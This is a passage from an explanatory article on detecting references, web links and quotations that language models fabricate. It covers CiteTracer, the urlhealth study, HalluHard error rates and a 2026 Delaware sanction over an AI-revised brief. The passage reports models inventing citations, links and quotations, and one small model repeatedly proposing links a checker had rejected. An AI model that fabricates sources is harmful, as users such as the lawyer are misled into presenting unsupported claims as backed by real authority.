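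Even CiteTracer would flag more real references than fabricated ones in most published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were fabricated in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references in PDFs would include 39 fabrications. If CiteTracer's error rates held, it would catch nearly all 39 but also flag about 680 real works. Li and colleagues say a person should verify every flag before an editor acts on it.

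CiteTracer's perfect score on the 271 uncertain references should be read cautiously, because all of them followed definitions that Li and colleagues had also built into the system. In 180 of them, the researchers had added an invented detail, such as a volume or publisher, that no database could contradict. GPT-5.5 labelled 174 of the 271 as hallucinated. These answers count as mistakes in the test, although in many cases the detail really was invented.

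The 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers are a more realistic test of detection. CiteTracer flagged 796 of the 807 from one conference and 133 of the 150 from another, and it marked the rest as uncertain, so none passed as real. This set contained no correct references, so it can't measure how often the system would wrongly flag one.

According to Li and colleagues, CiteAudit, another checker from 2026, gives only a real-or-fake verdict. It covers six fields by Rao and Callison-Burch's count. Li and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two checkers is more accurate.

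### Dead links and invented links

Assistants with web search often cite web pages, and a program can test a link by requesting the page. The request will fail if the model invented the address, but also if a real page has disappeared, which happens often. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none.

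Among ten systems, most of them from 2025, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated by this definition. Google's deep research agent, which writes long reports after many searches, had the highest rates on both measures. OpenAI's agent had a failure rate of 10.1%, but about two thirds of its failed links had once worked. Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had no stale links, which suggests that their failed links didn't come from search results, though this is based on only about 110 failed links.

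The main weakness of Rao and colleagues' method is that it can overstate hallucination rates, although they describe their rates as lower bounds. The archive has no record of many real pages, and if one of these pages disappears, the method counts its address as invented. The rates could also be too low, because some websites return an ordinary page for any address, including an invented one.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link checker called urlhealth and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere, the study gives GPT-5.1 a higher figure of 1.8% for likely hallucinated links alone, but few bad links remained by either figure. Some of the improvement may have come from citing less, since GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per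 question with the checker, compared with 46.4 in the main test.

The checker helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. In its final answers, 7.5% of links failed, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. For the larger models, the checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or led to a page that existed but was blocked.

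A working link is weak evidence for a claim, because the page may be about another subject or may have changed since the model read it.

### Matching quotations exactly

Checking a quotation is simpler than checking a reference if the program can open the source. The program first removes harmless differences between the quotation and the source, such as line breaks, end-of-line hyphens and the shape of quotation marks, then searches the source for the quoted words. If it can't open the source, it should report the quotation as unchecked, not as fabricated.

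A program that checks a quotation by matching characters instead of whole words will find "able to walk" inside "unable to walk". Ellipses are harder to handle. Programs usually split the quotation at each ellipsis and look for the pieces in order, but this can approve a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. If the source reads "The drug did not reduce mortality", the quotation "The drug did … reduce mortality" passes, because both pieces occur in the right order. Showing the reader the omitted words would expose the problem, and so would sending any quotation that omits a "not" to a person to check.

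Even if a quotation exactly matches the source, it may be attributed to the wrong person. A program can check the attribution only if the source clearly marks who is speaking.

### What search and checking leave behind

Web search reduces errors but leaves many. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. A second model followed the citations in each answer and read the full sources. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with search also hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Both models are now about a year old, and the conversations were deliberately hard, so these figures probably overstate the problem for current models in everyday use.

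These rates are also much higher than the share of fabricated fields or links in the studies above, partly because the questions were harder and probably also because the judge read the sources. Database lookups and link checks can't detect when a real work doesn't say what it is cited for. A quotation check can detect wording that isn't in the source, but only if it is in quotation marks.

This gap appeared in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side reported that the brief contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

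One remaining claim was that Delaware courts have said people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. As Will points out, the idea doesn't appear in that decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Deleting the quotation marks had turned a fabricated quotation into an unsupported citation. A lookup would pass the citation because the case exists, and an exact-match program would have no quotation to test. The lawyer had told the court that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

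Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the false claims and to say whether he had read the underlying decisions before filing the correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, dates the sanction to November 13, 2026, and adds that the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court fined him 2,500 dollars but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's incident register (2026).
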